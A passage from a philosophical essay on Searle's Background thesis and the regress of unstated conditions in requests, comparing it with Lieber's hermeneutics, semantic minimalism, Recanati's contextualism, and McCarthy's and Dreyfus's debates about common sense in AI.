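This pair of orders is weaker evidence than it seems, because the object changes along with the practice. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, reports an objection that the philosopher Christian Beyer made to a similar set of examples, in which Tom opens a door, Sally opens her eyes and a surgeon opens a wound. Beyer points out that only whole sentences have truth conditions, and these sentences contain different nouns, so their truth conditions can be expected to differ. Searle's turf farm example avoids this objection. The farm sells strips of turf to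 people who want a lawn quickly, and the boss tells a worker to cut half an acre of grass for a customer. The worker should slice the turf, much as one slices a cake, rather than mow it. The verb and the noun are the same as in an order to a gardener, and only the practice has changed.

Searle also uses sentences for which there is no practice, such as "Bill cut the sun" or the order "Go cut that mountain". He says people understand every word but do not know what would count as doing it. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Jafarov quotes, disagrees. She argues that a competent speaker knows that "John cut the sun" is true if John somehow severs the sun and false if nothing he does affects it. Jafarov sides with Borg and concludes that literal meaning is enough to determine conditions of satisfaction. Borg's condition may be enough for a theory of literal meaning, but someone carrying out a request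 needs more. Mowing and slicing turf both sever grass, so a worker who knew only that cutting is severing could not tell which the boss wanted.

Putting the missing information into the definition of "cut" would not help. In his 1992 book, Searle notes that most uses of the word presuppose solid objects that instruments can penetrate by physical pressure. If that were part of the meaning, the arrival of laser cutters would have changed what "cut" means, but it did not.

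### From assumptions to capacities

In 1978 Searle called these unstated things assumptions, and by 1980 he called them "assumptions and practices". In his book *Intentionality* (1983) he defined the Background as a set of mental capacities that are not themselves representations but enable people to represent anything at all. He also extended the thesis from sentences to intentional states, which are mental states about something, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Searle later admitted that he had little argument for the extension. He wanted the belief that Sally cut the cake to have the same content as the sentence "Sally cut the cake", which would mean that the belief needs whatever the sentence needs. The Background then can't consist of more beliefs, because those beliefs would need a Background too.

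Beliefs depend on other beliefs, and Searle called the whole web of beliefs and desires the Network. In an example that Jafarov quotes, Jimmy Carter forms the desire to run for President. Carter could have that desire only because he also believed that the country was a republic with periodic elections, wanted people to vote for him, and so on. A Pleistocene hunter-gatherer in exactly the same brain state, even one who uttered the same sounds, would not have wanted to run for President, because he would have had none of the other beliefs and desires which that desire requires.

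Searle then considers what would happen if someone tried to list Carter's Network. The list would soon include such things as that elections take place on the surface of the earth and that the things people walk on are solid. These seem to him too basic to count as beliefs, even unconscious ones. He would be surprised, for example, if the table he is working at gave way under his hand, which suggests that he has some sort of expectation about it. But he thinks he has know-how rather than a belief. He can sit at the table, write on it and stack books on it without also thinking unconsciously that it will resist his touch.

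The way people learn skills gave him another reason for the change. A beginner at skiing learns explicit rules, such as to put the weight on the downhill ski. Many cognitive scientists supposed that an expert still applies these rules, but unconsciously and very fast. Searle thought that the rules "become progressively irrelevant" as the skier's body learns to respond to the slope. In 1992 he added that the skier's intentions also change. An intermediate skier can intend to turn left, while an expert can simply intend to ski the slope. Searle's account is plausible, but the example does not rule out unconscious rules, because an expert who applied them would not be aware of them. His case against such rules depends on his regress argument, that a rule needs something other than a rule to apply it.

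Searle may have given up on beliefs too quickly. Jafarov, citing the philosopher Barry Stroud, argues that someone can have both the know-how and the belief. Carter knew what a surface was and what "solid" meant, so we could say he believed that the ground was solid. In support of his own view, Searle tells of a visiting philosopher who found his seminars on the Background unconvincing until a small earthquake struck Berkeley. The visitor then told Searle that he had never had a belief that the earth does not move, and had just taken it for granted. One person's report about his own mind cannot settle this, since a critic can say that the visitor had the belief all along and never noticed. But even if Carter did have the belief, he would still need the know-how, because someone could be convinced that tables are solid and not know how to sit at one.

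In the 1992 book Searle no longer separates the Network from the Background. He had come to reject the picture of the mind as a store of beliefs, most of them unconscious at any given moment. We say that Jones believes Bush is president even when Jones is asleep, but according to Searle his brain then contains only an arrangement of neurons that will enable him to think so when he wakes. An unconscious belief is therefore a capacity to produce a conscious thought, and the Network becomes the part of the Background that consists of such capacities. The revised thesis is that any conscious thought determines conditions of satisfaction only relative to capacities that are not part of that thought.

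### What "non-representational" means

Searle (2005), in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, counts anything that can have conditions of satisfaction as a representation. It need not be conscious, and it need not be a picture or a sentence in the head. A state or capacity is therefore non-representational if it has no conditions of satisfaction of its own, so that nothing could make it true or false, fulfilled or unfulfilled.

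By this test, the belief that people eat steaks at the table is a representation. A traveller who held it would be wrong in a town where everyone eats them standing at a counter. In 1983 Searle would have put this belief in the Network. The ability to eat a steak is not a representation, because an ability cannot be false, although a diner may have it or lack it and may eat neatly or badly. A diner who breaks a jaw and can no longer chew has lost the ability without having been mistaken about anything.

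Eating is representational, even though the ability to eat is not. Each mouthful has conditions of satisfaction, because the diner is trying to get the fork to the mouth and can miss. Searle holds that even the small movements within a deliberate action are intentional, though nobody forms a separate intention for each.

The test applies to what a person has, not to the sentences an observer could write about that person. Searle remarks that readers of Proust may find parts of an aristocratic dinner party puzzling, but can take for granted that the guests are not stuffing food into their ears. He uses the example to distinguish the "deep Background", which all human beings share, from "local practices", which differ between cultures. The sentence "People put food in their mouths" is true, but it doesn't follow that the guests believe it in addition to being able to eat. Similarly, "People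 eat steaks at the table" may state a belief that a tourist got from a guidebook, while it only describes the habit of an experienced waiter who just puts the plates there.

Schmitz (2013), in *Social Rules and the Social Background*, doubts that Searle can separate an ability from its exercise in this way. We normally classify abilities by what people do with them, so a mathematical ability is one people show by doing mathematics. If people show the ability to eat in intentional actions, it is odd to call the ability non-intentional. If the ability leads only to brain processes that never reach consciousness, it is hard to see what it contributes. Searle clearly holds that people show such abilities in intentional actions, and Schmitz thinks this leaves him with little beyond the negative claim that an ability such as skiing does not consist of stored unconscious rules. Even the negative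 claim is important for requests, because if it is true, there is no finished list in the waiter's head that anyone could copy out.

### Assumptions that are not assumptions

Schmitz also points out that Searle describes the Background in two incompatible vocabularies, sometimes as assumptions and presuppositions and sometimes as capacities, skills and habits. An assumption that the table is solid has a content and may be false, whereas the capacity to sit at the table has no content. Searle saw the problem and in 1983 called it "oxymoronic". He could not easily stop talking about assumptions, however, because his early cases rely on them. In the case of the cat in space, something people take for granted no longer holds, and it would be strange to describe that as a lack of skill.

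In 1983 Searle argued that words like "assumption" are misleading because they imply representation. In 1992 he explained why they are nonetheless partly right. Leaning on a desk presupposes that objects are solid, so a person doing it cannot consistently deny that they are. In that sense the person is committed to the proposition, without having any belief or other mental state with that content. Capacities also bring such commitments. In Searle's example, nobody can know how to chop wood without taking it for granted that an axe made of butter will not work.

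On Searle's account, an assumption is a proposition that an observer can state about someone exercising a capacity. This explains how a customer ordering a steak can rely on its not being encased in concrete without ever having thought about concrete. It also explains why Searle sees no paradox in writing a chapter about the Background. One can describe a capacity, just as one can describe digestion, but the description does not give the capacity's content, because a capacity has none.

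The answer fits the example of the desk better than that of the cat, because a person who leans on a desk is doing something with it, while a person who says that the cat is on the mat is not doing anything in particular with gravity. Searle would presumably point to the speaker's lifetime of standing up, lifting things and dropping them.

### The dispute with Dreyfus

Searle worked on these ideas alongside Hubert Dreyfus, his colleague at Berkeley, whom he thanks in the 1978 paper. The two taught seminars together and at first agreed on much, as Masís recounts in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate* (2019). Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had their own account of how skill replaces rules. In their account, a novice follows precise rules that ignore the situation. An advanced beginner learns from practice to notice things that the rules left out. A competent driver drives with a goal in mind instead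 of only following rules for operating the car. A proficient driver can tell from experience what matters in a situation, and an expert no longer needs the rules.

Searle and Dreyfus disagreed about what skilled action involves when a person is no longer following rules. Dreyfus held that such action, which he called absorbed coping, involves no representations. He thought a tennis player's stroke has "conditions of improvement" but no conditions of satisfaction. The player need not know in advance what a perfect swing will feel like. In his 2005 paper, Searle replied that having one kind of condition without the other is a contradiction. A condition is always a condition that something is the case, and a player who tries to improve a stroke can succeed or fail. He compared walking to the door without thinking about it with walking there in full concentration. The two feel different, but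 what counts as success is the same. Searle accused Dreyfus of a "phenomenological illusion", the mistake of supposing that a feature of the mind is real only if it shows up in experience.

Searle thinks the non-representational part of skill is the ability behind the action, and that the action is as much a representation as any belief, whereas Dreyfus thinks the action itself is non-representational. They also disagreed about where the Background is. Searle locates it in the brain, and Schmitz explains that by calling it mental Searle means only that it is inside the skull. Jafarov objects that this neglects the body. Dreyfus (1999), in *The primacy of phenomenology over logical analysis*, called for "a richer ontology" than one of minds and nature, and followed the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in proposing a third kind of being. Searle quotes the passage and replies that minds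 are part of nature, so the two are not separate kinds of being to which a third could be added.

Much of the disagreement between Searle and Dreyfus over tennis is about the word "representation". Searle defines it so broadly that anything a person can try and fail to do involves a representation, and he agrees that no sentences need run through the player's head. Dreyfus seems to have been denying the narrower claim that the player has the goal in mind.

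Kelly, who studied under both of them, thinks that their debates exaggerate the differences, but in *Closing the Gap* (2005) he finds a real conflict within Searle's own work. Searle holds that the content of a mental state must in principle be accessible to consciousness, but also that analysis can uncover conditions of satisfaction that experience does not reveal. For example, a person sees a truck only if the truck causes the visual experience, but this causation is not part of how the truck looks. Kelly proposes treating the causation as a condition on what counts as seeing and leaving it out of the content of the experience. One could treat the tennis stroke in the same way. A good stroke would have conditions, as Searle insists, but the player would not have to represent them.

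Where the Background is located is harder to settle by choosing words more carefully. Suppose an experienced waiter moves to a country where diners expect meat to arrive in slices on one large shared dish. The waiter has lost no skill and has the same brain as before, but now serves steak wrongly. Searle can say that the waiter lacks some local capacities, but nobody could find out which ones by examining the waiter. They would have to watch how people there serve and eat meals.

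## Whether every unstated condition can be put into words

The waiter who has moved abroad could ask a colleague how people there serve meat, and the colleague could explain it in words. Searle's regress argument implies that the colleague could never finish explaining. It runs as follows:

1. Whether someone has obeyed an order depends on conditions that the order does not state.
2. Anyone can state any one of these conditions by adding more words.
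3. The added words also depend on conditions that they do not state.
4. So no finite set of words states all the conditions.

An order with only one unstated condition would be enough to start the regress, so the argument does not depend on there being many.

### Fetching soup meat

The jurist Francis Lieber made much the same argument in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), a book about interpreting laws and constitutions. In his example, a housekeeper gives a servant money and says, "fetch some soupmeat." Lieber lists eight things that the servant must understand without being told. He should go as soon as his other work allows. The money is for the meat, not a present. The meat should be the kind this household uses for soup, and the best he can get at a fair price. He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, bring back the change, add nothing unpleasant or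 harmful to the meat, and remember that it is for the family, not himself.

Lieber then imagines that the housekeeper, afraid of a misunderstanding, had said all this. He argues that she still would not have ruled out every misunderstanding, because her eight specifications would have needed specifications of their own, and so on without end.

Lieber stops at eight specifications, but it is easy to continue from any of them. For example, the servant could obey the instruction to return the rest of the money by returning it to the bank that issued it, or by buying himself a beer first and returning what is left. So the housekeeper adds, "Give me everything you don't spend on the meat."

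In the third round, this sentence also has gaps. A servant could follow it and still hand over the money in ten years' time, throw it at her head, or change it into Prussian money on the way home. The housekeeper adds, "Put the money in my hand tonight, in the currency I gave you." A servant could follow this too and still wake her at three in the morning to press hot coins into her palm, so a fourth round could begin.

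Some of these gaps resemble earlier ones. The beer falls under Lieber's condition that the errand is for the family and not for the servant. Hot coins and thrown coins do harm, and Lieber had already excluded harmful additions, though only to the meat. A servant who waits ten years or wakes the housekeeper at three has not done the errand at a sensible time. If she had worded those three conditions more generally, they would have covered all these cases. Only the bank and the Prussian money would have needed new conditions.

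### Whether the conditions run out

The argument fails if the conditions ever run out, and the premise that added words depend on further conditions does not guarantee that they never will. The premise may mean only that each sentence depends on conditions it does not state. This is plausible for almost any sentence, but another sentence in the same text may state those conditions, just as an English dictionary explains its words using other words and is still finite.

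Alternatively, the premise may mean that any finite text, taken as a whole, depends on some condition that no sentence in it states. The conclusion then follows, but only because the premise already amounts to it. Let S be a finite set of sentences and D(S) the set of conditions they depend on. The regress continues forever only if every such S leaves at least one member of D(S) unstated. It is not enough for D(S) always to have members, since S might state them all.

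The evidence for this stronger premise is the same kind as McCarthy's evidence about boats, and it falls short of proof for the same reason.

Even a complete list might not be enough. Someone who knows no English cannot learn it from an English dictionary alone, although the dictionary defines all its words. A servant who understood "give", "return" and "hand" in some consistent but peculiar way could read the whole list without noticing anything wrong. Adding another sentence would not help him, because he would misread that one too. This argument is better than the one about endless lists, because it works even if the conditions are few.

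Lieber also set the very high standard of excluding all possibility of misunderstanding. Three words were enough for a servant who knew the household and wished it well. Lieber concluded that people must ultimately rely on common sense and good faith, and that beyond a certain point more words make matters worse. He blamed the endless repetition in English statutes on judges' strict adherence to the letter of the law, and noted that Sir Robert Peel had told Parliament how much he hated reading those statutes. Lieber thought that extra detail gives more openings to a reader who wants to twist the text. For example, a housekeeper who forbids a servant to put sand in the meat may give him the idea of using sawdust.

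### Rules for applying rules

Even if every list leaves something out, the housekeeper can add any missing condition later. So incomplete lists do not establish Searle's view that the servant relies on something other than representations. To establish that, Searle needs the point about misreading.

Searle borrows an example from Wittgenstein. A picture of a man on a slope may show him climbing up or sliding down backwards, and nothing in the picture settles which. An arrow pointing uphill would help only people who know how to read arrows. As Recanati explains Searle's reasoning, a second representation that interprets the first also needs interpreting, so it only postpones the problem. In the end, people can apply a representation only because it has a role in something they do.

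McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, sets out the same reasoning for rules. Someone asked for the sum of 367 and 25 correctly answers 392. The answer is correct only if the person applied the rule for addition correctly, since someone who answers 382 has also applied the rule, but wrongly. If a rule must also explain what makes an application correct, it has to be a second rule, about how to apply the first. People can misapply the second rule too, so a third is needed, and so on without end. The philosopher Robert Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on standards implicit in what people do.

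One might object that a person who can add has learned a general instruction covering every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an answer that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. This suggestion fits all the person's past sums, but it implies that they should say 68 plus 57 is 5. Citing a general instruction doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too.

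McCullagh accepts that rules cannot explain all correctness but denies that practices do any better, because people can get practices wrong too. Someone who crosses themselves the wrong way on entering a church is taking part in the practice, but the gesture is still incorrect. A second practice, judging how other people cross themselves, might explain what counts as correct. But people can also judge badly, and a regress of practices begins. McCullagh avoids the regress by denying that people can misapply a rule in every situation where they can apply it correctly. People argue about how to use many words, but hardly ever about simple sums. On McCullagh's reading, Wittgenstein meant that following a rule is itself a practice, not that rules rest on practices.

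This objection is less serious for Searle than for Brandom. Brandom wants practices to explain why an act is correct. Searle needs practices, or the abilities behind them, only to explain how a servant gets from words to an act without reading an endless series of further words. Servants do come home with soup meat, so they must be able to do this. But this ability does not explain why the butcher's was the right place to go, since a servant with equally smooth habits might have gone to the candle maker. Searle has a good argument that understanding an order cannot consist only of interpreting one sentence by another, but the regress does not establish the further claim that the rest consists of capacities without any content.

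### Whether the steak in concrete satisfies the words

The philosopher Jerrold Katz thought that Searle had confused what a sentence means with what people use it for. Wilensky's *A Framework for a Theory of Meaning* explains Katz's 1981 reply using one of Searle's cases. Someone has drugged a cat until it is stiff and balanced it on the edge of a stiff, tilted mat. The owner, who doesn't know this, asks a question and is told "The cat is on the mat." Searle thinks this is probably an ingenious lie. But if both people know about the tilted mat, and the cat might be on other objects nearby, the same words seem fine.

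Katz answers that the sentence means the same thing both times, and that whether it deceives anyone depends on how it is used. He treats the order to cut the cake the same way. Someone who runs over the cake with a lawn mower has not complied with the speaker's intention, but Katz sees no reason why the sentence's meaning alone should determine what counts as compliance. He accepted the consequences of this view. Acero reports that in 1990 Katz described cutting a lawn with a knife as merely an unorthodox way of cutting it.

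Wilensky thinks this reply succeeds against Searle but creates a new problem. If "on" has one meaning that covers a cat on a mat, a light fixture on a ceiling and a notice on a board, it must be something like "supported by". The literal meaning of "The cat is on the mat" would then be that the mat somehow supports the cat, and it is hard to imagine anyone using the sentence to mean only that. Wilensky therefore doubts that this is a meaning at all. He calls it the sentence's "primal content", from which people work out something more specific using what they know about cats and mats, just as they work out from "cut the cake" that they should slice it.

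Semantic minimalists hold a view close to Katz's. Cappelen and Lepore argue in *A Tall Tale* that context affects the content of a sentence only through a few obvious words such as "I", "here", "now" and "that". Apart from these, everyone who utters the sentence expresses the same content. They add that a speaker says indefinitely many other things by uttering it, some of which may be incompatible with that content. On this view, a waiter who brings the steak encased in concrete has done what the customer's sentence literally requests, though not what the customer wanted. Borg (2007) also defends minimalism in *Minimalism versus Contextualism in Semantics*, but finds Cappelen and Lepore's version not minimal enough.

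In *Literal Meaning* (2004), Recanati objects that speakers would often deny having said the minimal content of their sentences. On the minimalist view, someone who turns down food by saying "I've had breakfast" has said something that would be true even if that breakfast was twenty years ago. Recanati contrasts this with a real hint. If someone asked whether he can cook replies "I am French", both people know what he said and what he was hinting at. The person who turned down food is not aware of having made a claim about their whole life. A customer would be just as surprised to learn that what they literally ordered could come encased in concrete.

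Cappelen and Lepore reply that minimal content is a useful starting point because speakers and hearers are often wrong about each other's beliefs and surroundings, and a writer may know almost nothing about the reader. A hearer who knows only that somebody called Osama bin Laden tall at least knows that the subject was not Sweden or pig ears. According to *Liberating Content*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their papers, they also claim that minimal content lets people in very different situations agree or disagree about the same thing.

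Cappelen and Lepore also turn the demand for more detail against their critics. Many philosophers find it mysterious what being simply tall would be, and say that a speaker must mean something like "tall for a giraffe". Cappelen and Lepore ask whether to measure the giraffe to the fleshy tip of its ear or to the end of the hair, and with its neck stretched by its own effort or by a machine. They ask whether to compare it with living giraffes, French giraffes or all possible giraffes, and whether it has just had a bath, since they say that giraffes shrink a little afterwards. They argue that "tall for a giraffe" is no less mysterious than "tall". But their questions also illustrate Searle's regress, since each answer would raise more questions.

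The outcome of this argument matters little to someone carrying out a request, because the waiter has to know the missing conditions either way. But Katz and the minimalists show that the concrete case alone cannot refute the idea of a context-free literal meaning.

### Whatever can be meant can be said

In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle claimed that whatever can be meant can be said. He called this the principle of expressibility, and it seems to contradict the regress argument. If someone asks whether you are going to the movies and you answer "Yes", you mean that you are going, and you could have said "I am going to the movies". Searle inferred from this principle that vagueness and incompleteness are not essential to communication, because a speaker could in principle always replace an incomplete sentence with an explicit one.

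Katz held a similar principle, which he called effability. He thought that whatever a speaker means by a sentence in some context can be expressed by another sentence that needs no context. On his account, people say "Thank God, he's gone" for brevity, when they could have said that the man who just asked the stupid question about the relation between the mental and the physical has, thank God, left the room. But the longer sentence still depends on context to settle what time "just" refers to and which room is meant, and it assumes that only one man asked such a question.

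The philosopher Arthur Prior had used a very similar example in 1959 to argue for the opposite conclusion. He argued that no tenseless sentence containing a date could convey what someone expresses by saying "Thank goodness that's over." Effability also fits awkwardly with Katz's reply to Searle. As Wilensky presents that reply, the meaning of a sentence may contribute in an open-ended way to what counts as obeying an order. If it does, it is hard to see how a single longer sentence could capture everything that counts as obeying the order.

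In 1978 Searle insisted that the Background did not threaten his principle, since he had never claimed that any meaning was inherently inexpressible. Recanati looks for a reading of the principle that the Background does not threaten. Making an exception for words like "now" and "he" would not be enough, because Searle's examples still leave their conditions open after everyone has agreed on which time and people are meant.

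A more promising reading, which Recanati calls local expressibility, applies the principle to one condition at a time. The conditions still cannot all be stated together, which is global inexpressibility, because whatever a speaker says explicitly depends on something left unsaid. The housekeeper can mention whichever of the beer, the bank or the hot coins worries her, but each new sentence relies on conditions she has not mentioned. Searle came close to this view in 1969, when he remarked that a speaker can say whatever they can imply, but only by implying other things.

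Local expressibility is quite plausible if "saying" can include some showing. A cook who wants onions chopped to a certain size may have no exact words for it, but can hold up a piece and say "like this". Searle counted pointing at something as a limiting case of saying which thing one means. A condition can also be stated without describing the skill needed to meet it. "Don't spill the soup" states a condition clearly, even to someone who doesn't know how to carry a full bowl.

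For requests, this means that people can usually clear up a misunderstanding once they notice it, but they cannot prevent every misunderstanding. This was not enough for Searle's purposes in 1969, because he used his principle to argue that studying the meanings of sentences and studying what people do with them are the same study. They are different studies if every sentence leaves out part of what the speaker means.

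### Why slicing and mowing are different orders

Recanati thinks Searle may have had another defence in mind. Searle came to hold that thoughts depend on the Background just as sentences do. If so, "Cut the grass" could match the speaker's intention exactly, because the intention would be incomplete in the same way as the sentence. The speaker would have said everything they meant, even though what counts as cutting would still depend on the Background.

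Recanati objects that thoughts and orders are not incomplete in this way. In Searle's turf farm example, the words "cut the grass" can have the same meaning whether the boss wants the worker to slice the grass or mow it. But the two orders are different, because different acts would count as obeying them, and the boss's intentions differ too. An order or intention cannot stay the same if its conditions of satisfaction change.

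Searle wrote that the same sentence, with the same meaning, can have different truth conditions under different assumptions. Recanati suggests testing this by replacing "sentence" with "belief" and "meaning" with "content", which gives the claim that the same belief, with the same content, can have different truth conditions. Recanati calls this nonsense, and Searle's 1983 book supports him, since Searle writes there that nobody can have a belief or a desire without its having its conditions of satisfaction.

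Searle could point out that Carter and the hunter-gatherer might have had identical brain states and yet wanted different things, but a brain state is not a content that stays the same while its conditions of satisfaction vary. Recanati compares it to the written form of a sentence, which could also have meant something else if English had different conventions. Vision comes closer to what Searle needs, because something purely visual may stay the same whether a person takes a building for a house or for a film-set façade. Recanati sees nothing like this in beliefs and intentions.

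If Recanati is right, the regress applies to words but not necessarily to what people want. The boss at the turf farm may specifically want the grass sliced, even though the order also fits mowing and adding detail to it would not exclude every misreading. A worker who gets out the mower has then misunderstood the boss, although nobody could write down everything that counts as the right kind of cutting.

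Recanati has his own explanation of why words fall short. He imagines a learner, Tom, who hears people use a word in particular situations and tries it out in new ones. Others correct him when he gets it wrong. Tom ends up with a stock of situations in which people agree that the word applies, rather than a fixed set of conditions for using it. He applies the word to a new situation if that situation is similar enough to those in the ways that matter.

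The similarities that matter can change with the options being compared. Recanati cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who asked people whether Sweden or Hungary is more like Austria. If Poland is also on the list, people choose Sweden, because Hungary and Poland seem to belong together. If Norway replaces Poland, they choose Hungary.

Every situation in Tom's stock has indefinitely many features, and most never come up because all the situations share them. There was gravity every time he heard that a cat was on a mat, and no steak he ever saw was encased in concrete. These features become important only when one of them is missing. Even then the word may still apply, since people can call a piece of plastic a lemon if the setting makes their meaning clear. This explains why a list of conditions keeps turning out to be incomplete, and it doesn't require Searle's claim that what completes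 a sentence is mainly know-how. Recanati agrees that practical abilities are important, but doubts that they are why words need interpreting.

People's wants are not perfectly definite either. The boss may never have thought about how wide the strips of turf should be, and may not care. Kripke's sceptic raises a deeper difficulty, because the argument about "plus" applies to intentions as well as to words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday. Going to the theatre fulfils the intention and staying at home to grade logic exams does not, and the sceptic asks what fact about the person makes this so. A fully worded instruction in the person's head would not answer the sceptic, who could reinterpret that too. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and few people would disagree, but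 philosophers still argue about how to answer the sceptic.

Cappelen and Lepore raise a related problem for Recanati's view of what speakers say. They argue that if what someone says depends on what the speaker and hearer each believe, remember and notice, then neither knows all the facts that determine it, so neither has direct access to what was said. A customer can recognise a mistake without knowing all those facts, though the problem would be serious if the customer had to know them before ordering. For example, a customer can see that a steak in concrete is wrong without being able to list everything that makes it wrong.

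## Whether the two arguments set the same limit

McCarthy and Searle both conclude that nobody could list every condition a request depends on, but the limits they found are different. An errand that combines McCarthy's boat with Searle's cake shows the difference. Someone gives a neighbour a birthday cake and says, "Take this across the river to my sister."

McCarthy would ask what could stop the neighbour from delivering the cake. The boat needs oars and a sound hull, the river must not be in flood, and the sister must be at home. The neighbour may know what a successful delivery would be and still be unable to name everything that might prevent it. Searle's question is about what counts as a delivery. Suppose the neighbour rows across without trouble, pushes the cake through a sieve and hands the sister a bag of crumbs. Few people would say he had done the errand, even though nothing prevented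 him from doing it.

Searle's conditions help determine what task has been requested, while McCarthy's preconditions affect only whether it can be carried out. For example, a hole in the boat would prevent someone from crossing the river, but crossing the river would still be the task they were given.

| | Qualification problem | The Background |
|---|---|---|
| What goes unlisted | Whatever could keep the cake from reaching the sister | What counts as taking someone a cake |
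| Why | Somebody can always think of another obstacle | Any sentence that explains the request is itself open to misreading |
| What would solve it | A rule for assuming there is no obstacle until a fact points to one | A hearer with the right capacities |
| What follows for machines | They need defaults as well as a great many facts | Facts and rules are not enough, however many a machine stores |

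Either limit could exist without the other. If the neighbour never misread a sentence, Searle's difficulty would disappear, but a drifting log that nobody had listed could still hit the boat. If only three things could ever go wrong on a river, and the neighbour carried a card that named them, McCarthy's difficulty would disappear, but the neighbour could still think that crumbs count as a cake. A program could also overcome one limit and still fail because of the other.

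### Dreyfus's regress of frames

Hubert Dreyfus raised a difficulty that doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. He was teaching at MIT in the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky, the head of its AI laboratory, was convinced that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus recalls thinking that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. The notes from a lecture he gave at the University of Houston in 1998 give the example of driving on an off-ramp, where the road surface is relevant but the passengers' comfort is not. The driver doesn't have time to consider everything they know about cars.

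Minsky proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each with its essential features and the facts that normally matter. He called these descriptions frames (the frame problem is not named after them). A frame for delivering cakes might include the default that the cake arrives whole. Dreyfus objected that a program has to recognise a situation as a delivery before it can use that frame. To do so, it must pick out the situation's relevant features, which requires another frame, and so on.

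Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes Dreyfus's example of a program that interprets a picture. To identify two dots as eyes, the program must already interpret the picture as a face. To find the face among the shadows and highlights, it must interpret the scene as one where faces are likely, such as a home. To recognise a home, it must treat the people as significant and ignore the clouds.

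In Searle's regress, each sentence needs another to interpret it, so a hearer who has the right sentence may still misread it. Dreyfus's program has a similar problem, but it fails differently, because it may have the right sentence stored and never find it. A neighbour who knows that rain ruins icing can likewise set off under a black sky with the cake uncovered, because he didn't think about the rain. Adding more facts could make this failure more likely, since the program would have more to search.

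According to Dreyfus, AI researchers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they decided beforehand which few features could matter. McCarthy's blocks, with their three kinds of obstacle, are one such micro-world. Dreyfus thought people don't need frames because experience changes how situations look to them. Someone who knows a city well sees which way to go without first retrieving facts about streets and deciding which apply.

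### McCarthy's reply

Dreyfus made a related charge in 1972, that computers could not have "ambiguity tolerance", the ability to use a concept whose meaning is not fully settled. In *Ambiguity Tolerance and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, McCarthy (1981) agreed that intelligent behaviour needs this ability but thought Dreyfus was wrong to say that nobody could formalise it.

His example is a law against attempting to bribe a public official. Courts may apply it for years before one defendant says he didn't know the man was an official, and another says he mistakenly thought the man was one. A third let it be known that he would pay $5,000 to any official who could fix his drunk-driving conviction. No official could, so he argues that there was nobody he was attempting to bribe.

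McCarthy (1986), in *The rationalist approach to AI*, imagines an engineer who puts this law into a database that advises prosecutors. Twenty years later, a lawyer points out that the Governor never signed the commission of the man her client tried to bribe, so he was not an official. McCarthy argues that the engineer didn't have to foresee this. The program can assume that the law is unambiguous in each case unless someone shows otherwise. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1989), he adds that a program can deal with an ambiguity, once it turns up, by splitting the concept. Here one concept would cover bribing someone who is an official, and the other bribing someone the briber believes to be one. The program can handle ordinary cases as before.

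This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a programmer must settle every ambiguity in advance. It also prevents one kind of regress, because the program can act on its first reading without justifying it. But in McCarthy's example, a lawyer finds the ambiguity, and she has a reason to look for it because she is trying to keep a client out of prison. The neighbour with the cake has to notice for himself that something is odd, and noticing depends on the sense of relevance that Dreyfus was asking about. In *Winograd's vagueness*, a comment on a book by two other critics, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, McCarthy (1986) admitted that some of their examples would require "a considerable elaboration" of default reasoning.

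Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also suggested that children may learn how liquids and solids behave by collecting typical cases over years of play. There might be no theory simpler than a list of these cases, and the list would be useless to anyone who couldn't recognise similar ones. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) objected that he could not see how "typical" differed from the generality of a theory, and that the brothers had not described the ability to recognise similarity. His objection is fair, but defaults don't explain how people recognise similar cases either.

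McCarthy also told the brothers that an unsolved problem need not be unsolvable. Dreyfus had already conceded in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* that a list of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. But he thought the optimists had to show how a program could either include the human context or do without it.

### Contexts that nobody can list in full

McCarthy tried to include it. In the 1989 paper he writes holds(p, c) to mean that the statement p holds in the context c. The sentence "He's in the car" may hold in the context of one conversation, which settles who he is, which car it is and when. In the wider context of Stanford's computer science department in the 1980s, the speaker has to say something like "Timothy McCarthy is in John McCarthy's car." Where nobody knows which John McCarthy this is, even that sentence needs more words. A default rule carries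 statements from one context to a more general one:

(c1 ≤ c2 ∧ holds(p, c1) ∧ ¬ab1(p, c1, c2)) → holds(p, c2)

Here c1 ≤ c2 means that c2 is at least as general as c1, and ab1 marks the abnormal cases in which p does not carry over.

McCarthy claims that every context, however general, has unstated presuppositions, some about language and some about facts. He adds that a person may have access to each assumption separately, but nobody can list them all. This claim is very close to what Recanati calls local expressibility, although McCarthy came to it from programming. He concluded that a program must be able to leave a context when its assumptions fail. For example, a program might start with Boyle's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its pressure, and then detect that temperature matters too. It would need a way to move to a more general law.

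Hirst (1997) objects to treating contexts as formal objects that a program can enter, leave and put inside one another. McCarthy and his co-author Buvač treat them this way but decline to define "context". Hirst thinks this assumption is so deep that they never mention it, which would mean that McCarthy's notation for unstated assumptions itself depends on an unstated assumption.

### Relevance within a context and across contexts

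Wheeler uses "frame problem" broadly, to mean the difficulty of explaining how a machine could respond to whatever is relevant in its context. He divides the problem in two. The machine has to act flexibly and appropriately within a context. It also has to adapt to new kinds of context, and nobody can say how many kinds there are. A waiter who brings a sharp knife with a steak is responding to what matters within a context. If a customer with a fresh black eye urgently asks for a raw steak, the waiter has to adapt to a new context by realising that the customer may not want to eat it.

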